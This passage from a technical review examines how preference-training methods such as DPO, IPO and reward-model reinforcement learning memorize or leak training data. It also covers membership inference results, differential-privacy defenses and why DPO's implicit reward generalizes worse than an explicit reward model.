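Pappu and colleagues also discarded targets shorter than 10 tokens and targets that closely resembled part of the prompt. To catch a copied line inside a longer completion, they slid a window of the target's length along the completion and took the smallest distance between the window and the target. In one of their examples, the model repeats the target exactly and then keeps writing. The distance is 0.82 without the window and 0 with it.

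One fixed control model, trained on public code and none of the synthetic programs, replaced the separate control that each example would otherwise need. A separate control, trained on all the other synthetic programs, could guess some of an example's lines from the programs' style. The fixed control couldn't, so the reported rates may count some of those guesses as memorization.

### Programs with planted paths

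Google's Gemini Ultra wrote 6,554 Python programs for cryptographic tasks, such as generating an encryption key. All the programs use a nonexistent library called `legitimate_crypto`, so a completion that mentions it can't come from earlier training data.

For 3,562 of the programs, the target is a randomly chosen line with a positive label. The other 2,992 contain a line that opens a file. In 1,489 of these, the researchers replaced the file's path with an invented one that looks like personal data, such as `/MyDownloads/TaxReturns/DanielCarter`, and gave it a positive label. They kept the original paths in the remaining 1,503 and gave them negative labels. A reward model trained on this data should favor the personal-looking paths, which makes a leak more likely.

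There are only 100 invented paths, so each appears in about 15 programs. The fixed control helps here because a strict control, trained without just one program, would still have been trained on the same path in about 14 others.

These labels rate single completions as good or bad instead of comparing two answers. The 220-million-parameter reward model learned to score good completions positively and bad ones negatively.

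### The data at each stage

The table shows the share of examples that each model memorized.

| Training on the synthetic programs | Ordinary lines | Planted paths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reinforcement learning run started from the control model, so anything the policy memorized had to come from this stage. The reward model had been trained on the programs and clearly distinguished the planted paths from the original ones. The policy was also trained on prompts from the same programs, without their targets. Even so, it reproduced fewer than 1% of the ordinary lines and none of the planted paths.

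The policy could also repeat the prompts, since it reads them many times during training. Pappu and colleagues gave a trained policy the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 passes through the data, it did so for fewer than 0.5% of the prompts, even with a weak KL penalty. In a shorter test of 14 passes, raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the share of prompts it reproduced.

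Text from an earlier stage is harder to get rid of. In a separate run, a model memorized 319 of the ordinary lines during supervised fine-tuning and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward model that had never seen the programs. Between 43% and 47% of the lines survived, depending on the KL penalty. (The paper's abstract describes this as a majority, but it is slightly less than half.)

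The planted paths depended much more on the penalty. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced them in 54.8% of cases. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged at a penalty strength of 0.5, but lowered it to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005. Some of the last drop probably reflects general damage to the model, because its accuracy at filling single-line gaps on a coding benchmark also fell, from 51% to 22%. A developer who first fine-tunes on the chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue, therefore can't count on reinforcement learning to stop the model from repeating them.

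### A model that wrote only "#"

Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to 0.005 in the run whose reward model's training data included the programs, and the policy began to answer every prompt with "#", the character that starts a comment in Python. They suggest that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. The instructions to Gemini Ultra asked for comments, which make up 40 to 50% of the lines in the programs, and every randomly chosen line had a positive label.

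The policy in this run repeated no training text, but it exaggerated a pattern in the data. Comments made up just under half of the lines in the data and all of the policy's output. The formula for the best policy shows how a weak penalty allows this. At $\beta=0.005$, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

The explanation is plausible but untested, and one number in the paper doesn't fit it. The benchmark results list the same model, trained with an even weaker penalty of 0.0005, as filling 71% of single-line gaps correctly, which a model that writes only "#" couldn't do. Either the entry is a misprint or the collapse depends on more than the penalty.

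To exclude comments, the researchers trained another reward model on the path programs alone, so only the personal-looking paths had positive labels. They kept the penalty at 0.005. After 177 passes, the policy still showed no demonstrable memorization.

This protection comes from how rarely the policy writes such an answer, not from the objective. Suppose a path has 10 tokens and the policy gives each a 2% probability. At this penalty, a reward advantage of 0.2 would be enough to make the path the most likely answer at the optimum. But the policy would write it only about once in $10^{17}$ attempts, and reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that never comes up. The policy could learn the path gradually if the reward model also gave high scores to partial matches, but that evidently didn't happen here. The policy finds "#" at once because it is a single character that any Python model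 writes often.

A reward model can still memorize a good deal itself. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using a better control than a single fixed model. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to its correct label, minus the average for models not trained on it.

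Most pairs had low scores because the models also got them right when the pairs were held out of training. Pairs where the user had strongly preferred one answer scored higher, although an ideal model would memorize only the difficult cases. In PRISM, the source of the South African example, the strongest influence was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models learned to favor the style of certain language models and memorized the pairs that didn't fit this pattern. So a reward model trained on the South African pair could learn to favor text that sounds like GPT-4. In a second dataset, the reward models learned traits of a group of users who had joined in a later recruitment wave.

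### How far the comparison holds

Pappu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning through a reward model is safer than direct preference learning when the preference data is sensitive. The two runs they compare differ in more than the method, so their figures for ordinary lines, 0.9% and 18.2%, may support this conclusion less strongly than it seems.

The reinforcement learning policy was a Gemini model already trained on 14 billion tokens of code in the fill-in-the-gap format. IPO started from Gemma models, and its control was Gemma before any of this training. That control was probably worse at filling gaps. If so, it would have failed on some lines that a competent code model could guess, and the comparison would have counted those lines as memorized.

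Another problem is that direct fine-tuning used a learning rate between 0.005 and 0.01, more than a thousand times the 0.000003 used for reinforcement learning. In the 2025 conference version, Pappu and colleagues say they chose learning rates using validation loss and a coding benchmark. Yet the directly fine-tuned model solved 7% of that benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for the control. With a lower learning rate, it might have memorized much less. For IPO, they report neither the learning rate nor the number of passes through the data. Every ordinary line had a positive label, but they don't explain where IPO's rejected answers came from.

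The methods barely differ on the planted paths. A rate of 0.6% is at most nine programs out of 1,489, compared with none for reinforcement learning. One possible reason is IPO's fixed target, which at $\tau=0.1$ is a 148-fold increase in the odds. A path that starts with a probability of one in $10^{17}$ would still be extremely unlikely after that increase, whereas a predictable line of code might become the model's most likely output.

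It isn't clear whether DPO would have memorized more than IPO. DPO has no target margin, so it could widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers further and memorize more. But much of that widening could come from making the rejected answer less likely, which doesn't help a model recite the chosen one.

Pappu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning tests with a larger reward model and with Gemini Pro as the policy, on another code dataset and on ordinary dialogue. Few of the reward model's training examples showed signs of memorization in any test, and the share of memorized prompts stayed below 1%. These results show that reinforcement learning rarely copies labeled answers. They give only a rough idea of how much more a direct method copies, because the team ran IPO only on the synthetic programs.

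### Reinforcement learning since 2024

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports a similar result for the labeled text. Researchers planted random strings of tokens in documents used for reinforcement learning, then checked whether the trained model gave those strings a higher probability. The check scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The policy did pick up the reward model's learned preferences, but at only 17 to 23% of their strength in the reward model. The paper links this weak transfer to the KL penalty, which is consistent with the "#" collapse under a very weak penalty.

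Training prompts may be at greater risk of being repeated than the 0.5% figure suggests. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems. The group includes two members of the 2024 team. They gave the model only the opening of its chat format and generated 100,000 samples, some of which contained word-for-word copies of training questions. During reinforcement learning, the likelihood of one group of training questions rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the researchers don't know why.

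This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the reward came from correct answers rather than human comparisons. Barbero and colleagues also had no control model trained on different questions, so training on mathematics could have made all questions of that kind more likely, including those outside the training set.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that counting edits misses most of what leaks, and they estimate that string matching undercounts extraction at least tenfold. In one case, a different model reproduced a multiple-choice question from its fine-tuning data with the same wording but other numbers among the options. The two texts are 70% similar when compared by edits, which is too low to count as a copy, but they score 0.986 out of 1 on a measure that compares meaning. That measure suits a company worried about competitors rebuilding its dataset, but it suits personal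 data less well because a phone number with different digits isn't a leak.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to reproduce text that it memorized long before. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B, which was rewarded for factual answers and never for an email address. The model still became better at reproducing real email addresses that it had memorized, while its rate for invented addresses that it had never seen stayed at zero. This is consistent with the argument about the planted paths. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to find a string that the policy practically never writes, but it can make text that the policy already has some chance of writing easier to extract.

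### Using DPO to reduce leakage

In the ordinary lines that IPO memorized, the text at risk of being repeated had a positive label. Putting sensitive text on the rejected side instead trains the model away from producing it, and several groups have used DPO this way to make models leak less.

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) studied passages that models had memorized during their original training. For each model, the researchers took the 16,000 web passages that it continued most faithfully and had another model paraphrase them. They then used DPO to train the first model to prefer each paraphrase to the original. On passages that weren't in the DPO data, Llama-3.1-8B closely reproduced 15.6% of book excerpts before the DPO training and 1.6% afterwards. The rate for web excerpts fell less, from 33.4% to 21.6%.

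The rejected originals were essential. Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases alone reduced the book figure only to 11.8%. But DPO also suppressed copying that users might want, cutting the model's success at reciting well-known books and poems on request from 26.5% to 1.5%. The model's scores on knowledge and mathematics tests also dropped by a few points.

A second version tied copying to an instruction and reversed the labels whenever the instruction allowed copying. After this training, Tulu3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, kept nearly all of its ability to quote when it had permission and copied fewer web excerpts when it didn't. Chen and colleagues infer that the memorized text is still in the model. This is clearly true of the second version, because half its training favored copying, but it is only a reasonable guess for the plain version.

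In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, then ran DPO on 5,636 pairs in which the chosen text masked patients' names and the rejected text showed them. To test for leaks, they gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and counted how often it wrote any name from the dataset.

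| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1,940 | 1,604 | 1,163 |
| Llama 3B | 945 | 4,803 | 532 |
| Llama 8B | 1,781 | 5,469 | 18 |

The untouched 8B model (first column) had never seen the summaries and still produced 1,781 matches, presumably because many patients have common names, so this count needs a control. After DPO, the model produced far fewer matches than that, so it must have learned to avoid writing names in general, which isn't the same as forgetting particular patients. The count of exact names in the correct place fell from eight to zero, but eight is a small number to start from.

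Model size also seems to matter, though Szep and colleagues repeated the comparison with different random seeds only for the 1B model. DPO had no clear effect on that model. The average fell from 1,562 matches to 1,343, but the spread between runs was more than 1,000. Differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise during fine-tuning, lowered the average to 327.

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, mixed privacy pairs into ordinary DPO data. In each privacy pair, the chosen answer withheld an invented identifier that the rejected answer revealed. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the largest share of privacy pairs, the average log-probability per token of the identifiers' hidden parts fell from −7.3 to −31.9. They didn't test whether anyone could extract the identifiers.

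The −7.3 comes from a comparison model that had never seen the identifiers, so it had no memory of them to remove. DPO made the identifiers far less likely than they are in that model. The DPO-trained model won't recite such text under normal use, but the text's unusually low probability could reveal that it was in the training data.

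## Telling whether a comparison was used in training

Membership inference attacks, which check whether a known text was in the training data, can harm people even when the model never repeats that text. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a patient's conversation with a medical chatbot. If the attack shows that the developer trained on it, the attacker learns that the patient probably used the chatbot. Auditors can use the same technique to catch developers who train on data without permission.

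In 2024, Feng and colleagues at Amazon tested how well such attacks work after DPO and after PPO.

### The test

The attacker has the text of a comparison, the trained model and its reference model. Access to the reference model is realistic when a developer starts from a model with public weights. For each answer, the attacker divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model. Preference training should raise this ratio for the chosen answer and lower it for the rejected one, so the score for a whole comparison is the difference:

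$$\Delta\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the South African example, the Ramaphosa answer went from 20% to 40% and the Zuma answer from 80% to 60%. The ratios are 2 and 0.75, which gives a score of 1.25.

Feng and colleagues measure an attack's success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random comparison from the training set scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the score threshold the attacker uses to decide whether a comparison was in the training set.

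### DPO and PPO under attack

The experiments used two datasets. One has questions from Stack Exchange, where the chosen answer is the one with more votes. The other has pairs of texts based on IMDB movie reviews, where the chosen text is the more positive one. The table gives the AUROC for whole comparisons.

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
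| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, the attack nearly always worked after DPO and barely beat guessing after PPO, even though PPO also changed the model. Mistral-7B's average reward-model score rose from −1.953 to −0.771 with PPO and to −1.035 with DPO. PPO's higher score doesn't prove that its answers were better, because PPO trains for a high reward score. Its answers were also more repetitive than DPO's.

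Much of the attack's success comes from using the reference model. On single answers from the same DPO-trained Mistral-7B, it scored 0.80 for chosen answers and 0.76 for rejected ones, while six older attacks that don't use the reference model scored between 0.54 and 0.63. But an approximate reference is good enough. When the attacker used OpenLLaMA 3B as the reference for OpenLLaMA 7B, the AUROC for whole comparisons fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

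Among the GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), the larger ones were slightly easier to attack on Stack Exchange but harder on IMDB. For the three largest models in the table, the attack was about as accurate as guessing on IMDB comparisons under both methods.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to how easy the IMDB task is. Under DPO, Mistral-7B could distinguish chosen from rejected texts with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data. A model that has learned to prefer positive reviews treats new pairs much like the ones it trained on, so an attacker has little evidence for telling them apart. A low AUROC can therefore result from the model learning the task well, even if the training method doesn't protect privacy.

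PPO did leave some trace on IMDB. For chosen texts alone, GPT-2 large had an AUROC of 0.61 after PPO and 0.62 after DPO.

### Does the result hold in other DPO runs?

Feng and colleagues trained with DPO for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0005, about nine times the rate they used for PPO. Learning rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable, but a lower rate or fewer passes might have made it harder to tell which comparisons were used in DPO training.

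Two later studies applied versions of the test to other DPO-trained models. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, used OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with an assistant. The AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B.

In the experiment with invented identifiers, Yang and colleagues also attacked a version of Gemma 2 2B trained only on ordinary comparisons. They compared pairs that the training run had used with pairs from the same pool that it hadn't reached, so the two groups probably didn't differ in other ways. The AUROC was 0.80. The run ended before it had used all 1,000 pairs in the pool, so a DPO model can leak membership without many passes through the data. The exact figure is uncertain because each attack used at most 100 training pairs.

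These two studies confirm that DPO leaves a detectable trace of the comparisons used in training, though the trace is often weaker than it was on Stack Exchange. Neither study ran the attack on a PPO model.

### An argument from overfitting

Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the difference. They bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy, both on new prompts and answers and on the training comparisons. In the table, $\varepsilon_r$ is the error from estimating the reward, $\varepsilon_x$ the error from the limited sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ the error from the limited sample of answers.

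| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | $2\varepsilon_r$ | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_y$ |
| New prompts and answers | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x+2\varepsilon_y$ | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x$ |

(The paper's statement of the PPO bound on training comparisons has $\varepsilon_x$ as its second term, but the proof gives $\varepsilon_y$.)

DPO has the smaller bound on the training data and the larger one on new data. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO overfits more and is therefore easier to attack.

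This conclusion doesn't follow, because the bounds are only upper limits. Leaving out the KL penalty is also a problem, because it sets $\beta$ to zero. Since $\beta$ multiplies the whole margin, the real DPO loss then becomes constant. The proof therefore analyzes a simplified version of DPO that picks the labeled answer with the higher implicit reward.

According to a further proposition, the best possible attack gives a training example at least as high a probability of membership under DPO as under PPO. This attack compares the model's loss on an example with the loss expected if the example had not been in the training data. The proposition assumes that this expected loss is the same for every example, which is false because some comparisons are easy for any competent model. The proof also assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum.

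A last theorem drops the assumption of equal expected losses and gives a lower bound on the log-odds of membership for any method that overfits. But the bound is the logarithm of a probability minus a loss that can't be negative, so it never rises above zero. Log-odds of zero correspond to a 50% chance, so the theorem never guarantees that an attack will do better than guessing.

A simpler explanation is that the DPO loss keeps decreasing as the margin on a training pair grows, so training keeps widening that margin. The margin on a new pair grows only as far as the learned preference generalizes to it, and the attack detects the gap between the two margins.

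### What the test can miss

The attack suits DPO especially well because its score is positive exactly when DPO's margin is positive, and DPO trains that margin directly. PPO never trains on the labeled answers, so their probabilities are a poor indicator of whether a comparison was used.

Even for DPO, the score is not ideal, because the chosen answer's ratio can grow very large but the rejected answer's ratio can't fall below zero. Suppose DPO halves the probability of a chosen answer and divides that of the rejected answer by 1,000. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one rise 500-fold, yet the pair scores only 0.499. A pair whose ratios are 2 and 0.5 scores 1.5, although its odds rise only fourfold. This may be why the attack on whole IMDB comparisons did worse for the OpenLLaMA models than the attacks on single answers, whose results were between 0.59 and 0.61, and a better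 score might detect more.

More importantly, Feng and colleagues attacked only the policy, not the reward model. The reward model trains on the labeled comparisons with the same kind of loss as DPO, so its training pairs should also end up with larger score differences than new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues found this kind of memorization in reward models, though little of it for most pairs. PPO's low AUROC is therefore evidence only about the policy, and PPO would offer less protection if the developer also released the reward model.

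A reward model can leak information about the comparisons it was trained on, even if nobody releases it. Some services generate several answers and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) argues that each such choice reveals a little about those comparisons, and that the leakage adds up over many queries.

PPO also trains on prompts, but the test doesn't check for traces of them. There is evidence of such traces in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and there are no human comparisons. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each prompt from the model before and after training, and measured how much its success rate and distribution of answers had changed. The method identified training prompts with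 an AUROC of about 0.8, better than attacks based on the probability of a fixed text. It worked less well on prompts that the original model could already solve.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that this kind of training can change a model's behavior on training questions without making the reference solutions easier to detect by their likelihood. PPO with a reward model may not have the same effect, since human preferences come with no program to check an answer, but an AUROC of 0.52 on labeled answers doesn't rule that effect out.

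### Adding noise to the training

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. If $\delta$ is negligible and an attacker starts out 50% sure that a comparison was in the data, seeing the model can raise that confidence to at most 73% when $\varepsilon=1$ and 98% when $\varepsilon=4$.

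The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. When Gao and Yang used it for DPO with $\varepsilon=4$, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 for Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-2-2B and by 0.08 for Llama-3-8B.

Their own method, DPPrefSyn, does not train the policy on the private text. It sorts the private comparisons into groups with similar preferences and trains a simple reward model on each group. Another language model then writes five answers to each public prompt, and one of the reward models picks the best and the worst. Ordinary DPO then trains the policy on these pairs. The AUROC for detecting the private comparisons was between 0.50 and 0.51, about chance, even in a version that added no noise.

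The version without noise helps explain PPO's low AUROC. Its AUROC was also low, though its final training step was DPO, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for that result. Keeping the labeled text out of the policy's training was enough, at least with these reward models, which use only 20 features each and can't memorize much. But the policy didn't train on the private prompts either, so the experiment doesn't show how much the prompts alone would reveal.

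Models trained with DPPrefSyn also gave better answers than models trained on the real data in most tests, but much of that gain comes from the model that writes the synthetic answers. On Anthropic's dialogue data with $\varepsilon=2$, Pythia-2.8B reached a 56% win rate with DPPrefSyn and 37% with DP-SGD. The DPPrefSyn version had already reached 55% after fine-tuning on the synthetic chosen answers, before any DPO.

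Adding privacy pairs to the data, as Yang and colleagues did, is not a reliable substitute for these methods. With the largest share of privacy pairs, the ordinary comparisons were still as easy to detect as before, with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC across all sources fell from 0.80 to about 0.6 because the privacy pairs themselves were near 0.5.

### Protecting only the label

In many datasets the prompts are public and a language model wrote both answers, so the only secret is which answer a person preferred. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines preference privacy for this case. Its guarantee is like that of differential privacy, but for two datasets that differ only in which answer one label marks as preferred.

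Their method, PrivDPO, relies on the form of the DPO gradient. Reversing a label doesn't change the direction along which the pair can move the model. It only changes the factor that multiplies that direction, from $\psi$ to $\psi-1$. PrivDPO replaces this factor with a random one:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

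At the start of training, $\psi=0.5$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor in the update is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. Its average is still 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. Reversing the label swaps the probabilities but leaves the two possible updates the same, so an attacker who sees the update learns little about the label.

For a single pass through the data, this is mathematically the same as flipping 27% of the labels at random and training with robust DPO at that flip rate. Robust DPO adds $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ to the usual factor, and a flipped label reverses the sign. Flipping the labels once, before training, keeps the privacy loss from growing with further passes, whereas PrivDPO draws new noise each time. The flipped labels are also just as private when used to train a reward model.

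Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with ordinary DPO on flipped labels, without the correction. With $\varepsilon=1$ on Anthropic's dialogue data, Qwen2.5-3B reached 63.6% accuracy on new comparisons with PrivDPO, 60.3% with uncorrected flipping, and 64.8% with non-private DPO.

They also report that DP-SGD learned almost nothing on the same data, even with a very loose privacy budget of $\varepsilon=16$. Poor tuning may explain this. They kept DPO's usual learning rate of 0.0000005, while Gao and Yang searched for a suitable rate, chose one 20 times higher for Pythia-2.8B, and got most of DPO's usual improvement.

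To check for leaks, Jiang and colleagues gave an attacker a prompt and both answers. The attacker guesses that people preferred the answer whose probability rose more relative to the original pretrained model. A correct guess isn't necessarily a leak, because a model with good general judgment would also guess well. They therefore measure the memorization advantage:

$$\big[A(\pi_\theta,\text{train})-A(\pi_0,\text{train})\big]-\big[A(\pi_\theta,\text{test})-A(\pi_0,\text{test})\big]$$

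$A$ is the attacker's accuracy, and $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model. For $\pi_0$, the attacker picks the more probable answer. If preference training raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on training pairs and by 15 on new ones, the advantage is 10 points. The table gives the results in percentage points for Anthropic's dialogue data, the Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, a dataset of instruction-following comparisons.

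| | Dialogue | Summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |
| Flipped labels without correction, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

Part of DPO's advantage may come from the fine-tuning that precedes it. In Jiang and colleagues' standard setup, that stage trains only on the chosen answers, which already reveals the labels. PrivDPO's version of the stage trains equally on both answers.

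Preference privacy protects only which answer the person chose, not the fact that the comparison was in the training data. Both answers still affect the model. The guarantee therefore wouldn't protect the patient in the medical chatbot example, where the conversation itself needs to stay private.

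## Whether the learned preference carries over to new answers

A model that learned from the South African pair should also prefer a correct answer in different words or in another language. One way to check this is to train both methods on the same data and measure how accurately each method's reward ranks the answers in new comparisons. This reward is the reward model's score (the explicit reward) in reward-model reinforcement learning and the implicit reward in DPO.

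This accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the finished policy, which can rank a test set's answers correctly while writing poor answers itself.

### Equal on familiar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two rewards in Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model separately on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots' answers. They tested each trained model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set.

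| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

On familiar data, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is close to a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across all tests with a distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the test data), the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at most. The gap was consistent but small, since changing the dataset alone lowered the accuracy of both rewards by more than 10 points.

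The equal scores on familiar data partly reflect tuning. Lin and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and $\beta$ based on accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. The explicit reward models trained for one pass and the DPO models for two.

The other datasets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so the team also changed one thing at a time in tests with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new answers from Llama-3-8B, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward did better in both tests.

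There were exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. Lin and colleagues note that the gaps were larger when the training and test data differed more, as when training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar.

They also checked whether the difference affects a policy, using iterative DPO. Like online DPO, this method trains the policy on the best and worst of its own answers, here chosen from eight for each new prompt. The two runs differed only in the source of the labels. The table shows how often Gemma-2B's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, after a correction for length.

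| Source of labels | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Both policies were trained with DPO, so this result is evidence for using the explicit reward as a labeler, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than DPO. The experiment also used only one small model and didn't repeat runs to measure how much the win rates vary by chance.

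### How one comparison moves each reward

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the cause of the gap. Both rewards can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. They differ only in how the model turns an answer into a score.

An explicit reward is $u\cdot h(x,y)$, where $u$ stands for the final layer's weights and $h(x,y)$ for the hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network produces from the prompt and the whole answer. Suppose training takes one small step on a comparison and changes only the final layer. The reward of some other answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ then changes by

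$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta\,g\;h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the usual factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The new answer gains if its representation aligns more closely with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. Its exact words matter only through the representation. Because language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, a paraphrase of the Ramaphosa answer should gain too.

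An implicit reward depends on the probability of every token. The network produces a representation before each token, and the final layer turns it into probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The same small step changes the implicit reward by approximately

$$\Delta\hat r(x',y')\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\big[S(y_w)-S(y_l)\big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_k\sum_j \rho_{kj}(v)\;h(x',y'_{<k})\cdot h(x,v_{<j})$$

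Each sum pairs every token of the new answer with every token of a training answer $v$. Similar representations still matter, but now each pairing has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

$$\rho_{kj}(v)=\mathbb{1}[y'_k=v_j]-p'(v_j)-p(y'_k)+\sum_t p'(t)\,p(t)$$

Here $p'$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $k$ of the new answer, and $p$ is the distribution at position $j$ of the training answer. The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise.

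Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% and "certainly" 30%, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. If the training answer and the new answer both have "yes", the coefficient is 0.34. If the new answer has "certainly" instead, the coefficient is −0.46. So the contribution from "yes" in a chosen answer can lower the probability of a synonym, because the two words are alternatives for the same position.

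### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove how far this can go in a simplified case. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Training changes only the final layer, so the hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every answer in the training data is one token long.
- Both kinds of reward are capable of ranking every training comparison correctly.

With a small enough learning rate, both rewards then fit the training data perfectly. The test comparisons consist of tokens that never appeared as answers in training. On these the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout, because it scores the two answers equally and a tie counts as half. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly at least every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, where

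$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad u\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]\ge 1\ \text{for every training pair}$$

These weights separate the chosen and rejected training answers by the widest possible gap.

The 50% result can be proved from the structure of a language model's final layer, which has one row of weights for each token. Training changes only the rows for tokens that appear as chosen or rejected answers. If those tokens are "yes" and "no", the rows for "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the probabilities of these two tokens can rise or fall together, but the ratio between them stays the same.

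This theorem is consistent with Im and Li's, in which DPO learned to answer new prompts correctly, because there only the prompts were new and the answers were the same tokens in training and testing. If the representations don't reflect the difference that people care about, $u^*$ may rank few of the test pairs correctly, and the theorem then guarantees little for explicit rewards.

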